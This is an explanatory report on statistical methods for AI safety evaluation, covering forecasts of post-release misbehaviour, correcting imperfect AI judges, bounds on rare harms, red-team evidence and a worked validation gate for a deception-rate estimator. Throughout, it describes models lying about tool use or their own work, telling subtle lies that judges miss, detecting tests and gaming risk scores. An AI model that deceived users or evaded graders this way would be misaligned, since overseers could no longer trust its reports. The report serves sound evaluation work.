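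Timing also seems to matter. The first of these reviews cites an analysis of 16 studies of routine health data that were published before the corresponding trials. These studies overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality by about 31%, on a ratio scale. Another analysis, of observational studies in general, found an average gap of only 8%, which could have been due to chance. The two analyses covered different treatments, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would make sense if researchers who know a trial's result tend to produce estimates close to it.

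An AI developer can run the same kind of test, because it can observe at least some of a model's behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model, then measured the same behaviours in real conversations after its release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool.

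When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. These results are strong evidence that realistic prompts are better than deliberately difficult ones for forecasting behaviour in ordinary use.

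But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than a forecast of "no change since the last model". It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially, but nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. Its largest error was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of that error to differences between the simulated and real software, which they say they have since addressed.

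The forecasts were also less strictly prospective than Eichler and colleagues would want. OpenAI describes them as registered in advance. According to the paper, the researchers looked at the real rates only after finalising the predictions they analysed, but those predictions came from a method they had changed after GPT-5.4's release.

This kind of validation works only for models that a developer releases. If a forecast of high risk leads the developer to withhold a model, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, so the record will contain few of the cases that matter most. The record also depends on how accurate the graders are. Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable. But if the graders miss half of all lies both times, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are too low.

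### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If evaluators know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct the count. They need the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of bad replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable replies it leaves alone. Then

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge flags 4% of a model's replies and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the true rate of bad replies is (0.04 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 256 would be bad. The judge would flag about 205 of those, along with 2% of the 9,744 good ones, or about 195. That makes 400 flags, which matches the 4%, and nearly half of them are false.

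When bad replies are uncommon, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge flagged 10 of 500 replies that people had labeled acceptable, a 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 96.4% to 98.9%. The corrected rate would be about 0.5% at the low end of that interval and about 3.7% at the high end, before allowing for any other uncertainty. A specificity of 95% would give a negative rate, so that value is probably too low.

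The judge's sensitivity may also change from one model to the next. Suppose an old model lies in 4% of replies and the judge catches 80% of the lies. Including false alarms, it flags about 5.1% of replies. A new model lies in 6% of replies, but more skilfully, so the judge catches only 40% of the lies and flags about 4.3% of replies. Flags fall even though lying has increased by half. Evaluators who measured the judge's sensitivity on the old model, or on planted lies, would miss the increase. Many graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly.

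Sometimes evaluators have no trustworthy labels, for instance because people can't reliably spot a model's lies. Medical statisticians have the same problem when no test for a disease is definitive. In 1980, Hui and Walter published a method for estimating the error rates of two imperfect tests from the pattern of agreement between them.

A simple example shows why this is possible. Suppose two judges examine the same 1,000 replies and never flag an acceptable one. Each flags 80 replies, and they agree on 64 of them. The first judge therefore caught 64 of the 80 bad replies that the second one found, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. If its 80 flags are 80% of the total, there are 100 bad replies. The judges found 96 between them, so neither caught the other four.

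Real judges also raise false alarms, which adds more unknowns. The Hui-Walter model uses two sets of replies with different rates of misbehaviour, such as replies to ordinary and to suspicious requests. The six unknowns are the true rate in each set and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Each set can be divided into the shares of replies flagged by both judges, only the first, only the second, and neither. These four shares add up to 100%, so each set gives three independent numbers. Together, the two sets give six numbers, which are enough to solve for the six unknowns as long as the judges do better than chance.

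The solution assumes that the judges have the same error rates in both sets, and that their errors are independent once the true quality of a reply is known. Independence is unlikely if both judges are language models trained on similar text. Suppose both catch every crude lie and miss every subtle one, and half of all lies are subtle. If 10% of replies in one set and 40% in the other are lies, both judges will flag the same 5% of replies in the first set and the same 20% in the second. The model will then estimate that the judges make no errors and that the lying rates are 5% and 20%.

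With six numbers and six unknowns, no data are left to test the assumptions. A third judge would provide 14 numbers for eight unknowns, so some violations would show up as a poor fit. But a third judge with the same blind spot would agree with the others. It would be better to combine measures that fail for different reasons, such as a language model that reads the reply and a program that checks the record of what the tested model did.

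### How wrong would an assumption have to be?

When evaluators can't test an assumption, they can still work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Drug statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis, a form of sensitivity analysis.

Suppose that in the blood-pressure trial, the drug beats placebo by 6.25 mmHg among patients who stayed, and a fifth of the drug group left. The trial succeeds if the estimated difference is at least 3.9 mmHg. Each 1 mmHg by which the patients who left did worse than those who stayed would lower the estimate by 0.2 mmHg, so the trial would fail only if they did nearly 12 mmHg worse. If they lost all the drug's benefit, as the "jump to reference" option in rbmi assumes, they would do 6.25 mmHg worse. The result therefore holds unless they ended up about 5.5 mmHg worse off than people on placebo. The data can't rule this out, but doctors who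 know the drug can judge whether it is plausible.

The same approach works for a release decision. Suppose a developer will release a model if it complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests in real use. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, a judge finds that the model complied with 10, so the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 1.8%. The developer doesn't know how many cases of compliance the judge missed, or how much more often the model will comply when it doesn't recognise a test. The table shows how far the real rate could exceed the test rate before the decision changes, assuming the judge raises no false alarms.

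| Share of harmful replies the judge catches | Upper limit for the rate in the test | Real rate could be higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 3.1% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 4.6% | 1.1 |

Looking at either assumption alone would make the decision seem safer than it is. With a perfect judge, the developer could tolerate a real rate 2.7 times as high as the rate in the test. With a judge that catches 60% of harmful replies, a real rate 1.6 times as high would be enough to change the decision.

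The analysis doesn't show which row is right or how large the factor is, and a developer who sees the table first may be tempted to call any convenient value plausible. Evaluators can avoid this by using evidence from elsewhere to agree on a plausible range before the test. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, and the worst was off by a factor of 21. Those forecasts used realistic conversations, so a test made of artificial requests could easily be further off. Given errors of this size, even the top row allows too small a margin of error.

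A larger test would help, but only to a limited extent. If the developer sent 10,000 requests and the model again complied with 1% of them, the factor in the top row would rise from 2.7 to about 4.1. At that rate, the factor could never exceed 5, however many requests the developer sent, because 5% is five times 1%.

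## How much can a clean test result say about rare harm?

The developer in the last example had ten harmful replies to count. Tests for the most serious harms often find none, but the true rate may still be above zero, and statisticians can work out how high it could be.

Suppose each of n independent test prompts has the same chance p of producing a harmful reply. The chance of no harmful replies at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

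(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.) AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gave no harmful replies to these prompts could still have a harmful-reply rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174.

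Much lower rates can matter when many people use a model. At 100 million uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 100 failures a day. A model with that rate would pass a 520-prompt test 99.95% of the time. Bringing the upper bound down to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts without a failure.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn test results into an expected number of failures, and treats each use as independent. If uses aren't independent, the average stays the same but failures can cluster. For example, if they all come from a trick that spreads online, an average of 100 failures a day could mean none for 29 days and 3,000 on the thirtieth.

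### How far a clean result shifts the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. To measure this, Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, one twice as high as the other. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

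Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A model with the 1% rate would give no harmful replies to 458 prompts about 1% of the time, and a model with the 0.5% rate about 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.1, so a clean result lowers the developer's probability for the 1% rate from 50% to about 9%.

The same kind of test is much less useful for distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The chance of a clean result from 520 prompts is 59% under the higher rate and 77% under the lower one. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

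The table shows how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds by a given factor when the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Higher rate | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift the developer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift.

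Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds by less than half if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The choice to compare a rate with half that rate is somewhat arbitrary. Comparing a 1% rate with a rate of zero instead would roughly halve the number of clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift, to 230. But this choice matters much less than the rate being tested, since going from 1% to 0.001% multiplies the number needed by a thousand.

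A single harmful reply can also be evidence for either a higher or a lower rate of harm, depending on which rates are compared. With 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful replies at a 1% rate and about half as many at 0.5%, so finding exactly one is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, finding exactly one is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

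### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Developers also hire experts who attack a model many times and change their approach as they learn. Kaur applies the same formula to these campaigns, replacing the two harm rates with a campaign's success rates against unsafe and safe models.

How informative a failed campaign is depends on how often the campaign succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1). A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. If another campaign also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the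 odds by only 1.5. Even five independent failures of this second campaign would shift the odds less than one failure of the first.

To estimate both success rates, evaluators need models they already know to be faulty or harmless. The models with planted faults described earlier could supply the first rate, and harmless models the second. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests give the right result on them. The estimate will be too optimistic if the new model detects that it is being tested and the reference model didn't.

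### What counts as an independent trial

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first expert learned.

Fixed lists often contain rewordings of the same request. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten rewordings, with a correlation of 0.1 between scores within each group, the design effect would be 1.9. The test would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. Evaluators have to estimate that correlation from tests that found some failures, because every score in a clean result is the same.

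It is also easy to count the wrong thing. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's Claude 2 produced a reply judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic's from tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google's from challenges with 5 to 30 attempts each. Putting these counts straight into the rule of three would give bounds on three different quantities.

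### Failures nobody has seen before

A developer can fix the failures that testing reveals, but there may be other kinds that haven't appeared yet. The Good-Turing estimator, a classic method, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 5,000 test sessions include ten kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 10/5,000, or 0.2%.

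If a developer recalculates an ordinary upper bound on the chance of a new failure after every session, and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, they make the same mistake as a sponsor who looks at a trial twice without correcting the threshold. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a simple Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated looks. The basic method assumes that test sessions resemble real use, although an extension allows for known differences. The bound also treats all failures alike, so a 0.2% chance of a new failure could mean a 0.2% chance of a formatting error or of a deleted database.

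### Extrapolating from near misses

A model that gives a harmless reply to a request can still give a harmful one when it is sampled again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply to each, but complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request.

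Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden variation to forecast failures. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, as queries become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving with each tenfold step, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻², or 1%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability of at least 10%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore reveal the risk of a serious failure that was very unlikely to occur during the test.

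Jones and colleagues do this by giving each query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. They assume that among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, gives conditions under which the line should be roughly straight.

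To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they usually measured the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence of instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

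In these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what can go wrong when queries are more varied. The method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual encoding that gets a harmful reply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 2% chance of including one, so the line will usually be fitted only to the other queries and predict that the worst of 100,000 queries gets a harmful reply 10% of the time. But 100,000 queries would contain about two with the encoding, each with a 90% chance of a harmful reply.

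Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts for all eleven models were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the forecasts were typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. Part of the difference from Jones and colleagues' results may be due to the smaller tests, but real users also send a wider mix of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This worked in two artificial settings, but they warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

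Evaluators can rely less on extrapolation if they make failures more common in the test and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered model. If 200 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each was 4,000 times as likely as in the original, the original model's rate is 200/500 × 1/4,000, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It requires access to the model's internal workings, and each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. When a request about spreading xenophobia was reworded 25 ways, one version raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

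*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior from a model's replies alone. The method finds, for example, the worst tenth of cases, then the worst tenth among prompts similar to those, and so on. Three such steps followed by a final one of 20% give a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The researchers tested the method on excessively long and repetitive replies. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use because the prompts are artificial.

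### Approving a medicine and continuing to watch

Medical trials have the same statistical limit. Regulators approve most products after trials with at most a few thousand or tens of thousands of people, then look for rarer harms once many more people are using them.

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control groups. Even if the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the vaccinated group by chance about 39% of the time.

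US health officials suspended use of the vaccine in July 1999 after doctors began reporting cases, many within a week of vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, so only one extra case could have been expected in the trials. The main safety trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

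An AI developer can in some ways monitor its product more closely than a vaccine maker can, because it may have records of most conversations. It can also change or withdraw a model within hours. But a rare failure is hard to find among 100 million conversations a day. An automated monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day.

Monitoring after release can find failures that are too rare for any realistic test to catch. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, yet with 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times daily. But their measurements after release left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so they would have missed a failure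 that occurred only in those uses.

Monitoring can also give early warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability so far, since it may rise before the model gives a single harmful reply. A gradual release would limit the damage in the meantime. If a developer allowed a million uses a day and found no failures in three days, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in a million by the rule of three. That assumes the monitor catches every failure and the early users resemble the later ones.

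Some harms never appear in a developer's records. A user might get instructions from a model and act on them months later, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to run can't monitor or recall the copies. Even when a harm is visible, it may be hard to tell whether the model caused it. Investigators could compare vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones, but if a model reaches nearly everyone at once, few similar people are left for comparison.

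Monitoring for harm after release also works only if society can tolerate the first few cases. Doctors can usually treat intussusception, and officials stopped the vaccinations after a small number of reports. If a single AI failure could help someone start an epidemic, finding it on the first day would be too late.

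## What would a validation gate for an AI evaluation statistic contain?

If some harms are too severe to discover after release, a developer has to rely on statistics computed beforehand, and someone has to decide when those statistics are good enough. Most parts of such a check already exist, and the most complete set is in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

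The draft has seven steps. The company defines the question the AI model will help answer, defines the model's context of use, and assesses the risk of relying on it. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, and reports the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, the company or FDA decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

The third step, assessing model risk, determines how much evidence the company needs. Model risk depends on the consequence of a wrong decision and on the model's influence, which is how much the answer relies on the model rather than on other evidence. In one of FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model is the only basis for deciding which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Both influence and consequence are high, so the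 risk is high. In another, an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A mistake would still matter, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium.

FDA expects stricter performance criteria for riskier models but sets no numbers. The company must test the model on data it did not use to develop it, for instance from a different clinical trial, and report confidence intervals. It should also describe the reference method that supplied the correct answers, and how accurate that method is. (AI developers often call the data they use for tuning "validation data". FDA avoids the word in that sense.)

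In this scheme, adding a second source of evidence lowers the model's influence. That is reasonable for the vials, because a physical measurement and a camera fail for different reasons, but it would be less reasonable for two AI judges that miss the same lies. In *VITAL* (2026), Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, propose a stricter framework for validating AI agents in drug development. They rate the risk before counting any safeguards, and treat human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing.

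FDA's framework was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. Drug Discovery News lists it as awaiting finalisation. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the pace of the agency's AI policy had become uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer had left.

### What AI guidance already asks for

Guidance on AI evaluation covers the test in more detail than the estimator. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the shared advice of the network's ten members, including the US, the UK and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, justify their choice of tasks, and check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover how to interpret the results, or tests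 of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as those that measure a deception rate.

The same document notes that the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements apply to an evaluation as a whole. A biased estimator would undermine its validity, but a developer can't tell from these three terms what error rates to aim for or how to measure them.

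In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, it asks for confidence intervals or standard errors. Reporting these is useful, but an evaluator can report a "95%" interval without knowing whether its coverage is close to 95%.

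In NIST's companion report, Keller and colleagues do address the estimator. They ask evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions behind their statistical model. The kind of accuracy can change the conclusion, because two AI models may differ significantly on the exact questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions.

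STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers a third thing, what the developer tells the public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria. A developer should report uncertainty and the number of runs, say whether anyone compared an automated grader with people, and state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out and whether it chose those scores before running the test. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws.

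### Eight steps and an example

The table sets out a possible gate for an evaluation statistic. Each step has a precedent, but combining the steps and requiring all of them for approval is an inference from drug-trial practice.

| Step | Existing basis | What is inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Context of use and estimand | FDA's draft; Keller and colleagues | Requiring both in one statement |
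| 2. Tolerable errors | Error limits in drug trials | Presuming that a model is dangerous; the numerical limits |
| 3. Simulation over stated scenarios | FDA's requirements for complex trial designs | Applying them to a release rule |
| 4. Blind test on known answers | FDA's rule on independent test data; auditing games | A pass mark for each kind of fault |
| 5. Comparison by outsiders | Recommendations from methods researchers | Making it compulsory |
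| 6. Independent rerun of the code | Practice in trials units; FDA's code checks | Saving the AI judge's verdicts as well |
| 7. Running beside the old method | Proposals for testing new methods in drug trials | Letting the old method decide meanwhile |
| 8. Limited approval that expires | Regulators' limits on use; FDA's plans for retesting | A fixed expiry date |

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how often a new model deceives users about its own work, for instance by saying it ran a test when it didn't. Staff currently take a random sample of 2,000 "work reports", the replies in which the model tells a user what it has done, and compare each with a log of what the model actually did.

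A team in the company proposes a cheaper estimator. An AI judge reads 20,000 work reports, one from each of 20,000 simulated conversations, and people check only the ones it flags. The judge caught 320 of 400 known lies by older models, or 80%, so the team corrects for the lies it misses:

estimated rate = confirmed lies / (20,000 × 0.8).

If the judge flags 280 reports and people confirm 80 lies, the estimate is 0.5%, and the staff have read 280 reports instead of 2,000. The team wants the company to use this estimate as a release criterion.

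### What is the number for, and how wrong may it be?

In step 1, the team writes down the context of use, stating that the company will use the estimate alone to decide whether a model is honest enough to release to ordinary chat users. In FDA's terms, the estimate's influence and the consequence of an error are both high. If the company used the estimate only to decide which models to audit more closely, the influence would be lower and weaker evidence might be enough.

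The estimand is the share of work reports that are deceptive. If the team defined it only as "how often the model lies", a manager might take a rate of 1% to mean that the model lies in one conversation in a hundred. But if each conversation contains ten work reports and the lies are independent, nearly 10% of conversations will include a lie. The manager would then approve a model that deceives far more users than expected, even though the estimate was accurate.

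The team also has to say where the rate applies. The company cares about real use, but before release it can measure only simulated conversations. It would not accept a rate of 3% in real use, so it sets the limit in the simulation at 1%. This margin allows for a threefold error, but the forecasts by Williams and colleagues suggest that it will not always be enough.

Step 2 sets how often the test may err. The company presumes that a model is too deceptive until the test shows otherwise. A model with a true deception rate of 1% in the simulated conversations should pass no more than 2.5% of the time, however its lies are distributed. A model with a rate of 0.5% should pass at least 80% of the time, so that the company doesn't delay acceptable models too often. The 2.5% limit comes from drug trials and has no special justification for AI. A company that thought a wrong release would do more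 harm could choose a lower limit.

The company has to choose these numbers before it sees any results for the model. Otherwise it could raise the limit to 1.2% when a model it wants to release scores 1.1%, and no later check on the estimator would reveal the problem.

### Simulating the release rule

The judge may not catch exactly 80% of a new model's lies, so the team designs a release rule that should work as long as the judge catches at least 70%. A model that lies in 1% of its work reports would then produce an average of at least 140 confirmed lies. The team proposes to release a model if it produces 116 or fewer.

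For step 3, a statistician simulates the rule with known deception rates. This step is based on the simulation report that FDA asks for in its programme for complex trial designs. The most important scenarios vary the share of lies that the judge catches, because the new estimator depends on that share and the old method does not. The table shows results for a model with a true deception rate of 1%, which should almost never pass.

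| Share of lies the judge catches | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | less than 0.1% |
| 70% | 2% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 50% | 95% |

The simulation also needs scenarios in which lies cluster within conversations. Suppose the team had taken five work reports from each of 4,000 conversations, and the correlation between reports in the same conversation was 0.25, because a model that lies once tends to keep up the lie. The variance of the count would double, and even with a judge that catches 70% of lies, a model at the limit would pass about 8% of the time. The team could avoid this by taking one report per conversation.

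The full table shows reviewers that the rule is safe only if the judge catches at least 70% of lies. A statistician who simulated only the 80% scenario would have missed this condition and concluded that the rule was extremely safe. The simulation can't show whether the judge catches that many, so the method goes on to step 4 with that question still unanswered.

### The blind test sends it back

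A blind test uses cases whose answers the team doesn't know. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that scores AI models on data kept from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme initially covers models that interpret images, but the same precaution applies to a judge, because a team that had seen the test lies could have adjusted the judge until it caught them.

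In the example, an outside group trains several models to deceive users and collects 600 of their lies. Half are crude, such as claiming to have run a test that does not appear in the log. The other half are subtle, such as running five tests and reporting only the two that passed. The group mixes these lies with honest reports and sends them all to the judge. To pass, the judge must catch at least 70% of each kind of lie, a threshold agreed in advance.

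The judge catches 276 of the 300 crude lies (92%) but only 144 of the 300 subtle ones (48%). Its overall rate is exactly 70%, so a pass mark based on the average would have let it through. But the outside group chose the even mix of crude and subtle lies, and a new model might tell mostly subtle ones. A model that told only subtle lies, in 1% of its work reports, would pass the release rule about 98% of the time, so the reviewers send the estimator back.

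FDA's draft gives a company five options when a model falls short: add other evidence; test more rigorously or develop the model with more data; introduce controls to reduce the risk; change the modelling approach; or reject or revise the context of use. Here, the team could have kept the estimator to select models for a closer audit, a use in which a missed lie matters less. It could also have retrained the judge on subtle lies, but then the estimator would fail again when a model lied in a third way.

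The team instead changes the estimator so that it no longer assumes how many lies the judge catches. People still check every flagged report, but they also read 2,700 random reports from those the judge did not flag:

estimated rate = confirmed lies / 20,000 + unflagged share × (missed lies found / 2,700).

Suppose the judge again flags 280 reports, of which 80 are lies, and people find three lies among the 2,700 unflagged reports they check. The flagged lies contribute 0.40% to the estimate and the unflagged lies contribute 0.986 × 3/2,700, or 0.11%, for a total of 0.51%. To find the upper end of a 95% interval, the statistician takes a margin for each part from its exact interval, which gives 0.10 and 0.21 percentage points, and combines them as √(0.10² + 0.21²) = 0.23. The upper end is therefore about 0.74%, which is below the limit of 1%.

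A new estimator has to go through the earlier steps again. In the new simulation, a model at the limit passes at most about 2.5% of the time, whatever share of lies the judge catches. A worse judge now makes the estimate less precise instead of making the model look more honest.

The second blind test needs new lies, because the team has learned from the first set. It also has to test the human readers, because the estimator now depends on them to recognise lies the judge missed. The readers identify 291 of 300 new lies, or 97%. At that rate, an estimate of 1% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.03%. The reviewers accept this error, but would have sent the method back again if the readers had missed a third of the lies.

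### Comparing and reprogramming

In step 5, people who did not invent the new method compare it with the old one, because Buchka and colleagues found that inventors' comparisons tend to be too favourable to their own methods. None of the AI guidance described above appears to require such a comparison.

The team's baseline is the company's existing practice of reading 2,000 random reports. The outsiders notice that the revised method requires people to read nearly 3,000, so they raise the baseline to 3,000.

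| Method | Share of lies the judge catches | Chance that a model with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 2,000 reports | no judge | 70% |
| Old, 3,000 reports | no judge | 88% |
| New | 80% | 99% |
| New | 50% | 94% |
| New | 0% | 85% |

Much of the apparent improvement from 70% to 99% came from reading more reports. The new method is still better with a good judge and slightly worse with a useless one. The team originally proposed it to save reading, which it no longer does, but it delays fewer acceptable models for the same effort. If the outsiders had found no advantage, the company would have had no reason to accept the extra complexity.

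In step 6, a programmer outside the team recodes the calculation from its written description and runs both programs on the same data. FDA's draft also asks for checks that the code is free of errors and the calculations are accurate. A faulty program could plausibly divide the missed lies by 20,000 instead of scaling up from the 2,700 reports that people read. If people confirmed 100 flagged lies and found 20 missed ones, the correct estimate would be about 1.2%, but the faulty program would give 0.6% and the company would release the model.

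The second programmer needs the judge's saved verdicts as well as the code, because a language model may grade the same report differently the next time. Without the saved verdicts, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from a bug or from the judge. In the example, the two programs agree on every dataset.

### A trial period and a limited approval

For the next four releases, the company uses both methods but bases its decisions on the old one. This is step 7, and it follows the advice of Eichler and colleagues to test a new method prospectively before anything important depends on it. The company should decide beforehand how long this period will last, because otherwise it may switch methods as soon as the new one gives the more convenient answer.

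A disagreement between the two estimates on a single model is weak evidence of bias. If the true rate is 0.5% and the judge catches 80% of lies, the standard error of their difference is about 0.15 percentage points, so estimates of 0.5% and 0.7% could easily differ by chance. Over four such releases, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.07 points. A steady gap of 0.2 points would then probably be a real bias, but a gap of 0.05 points would still be too small to detect.

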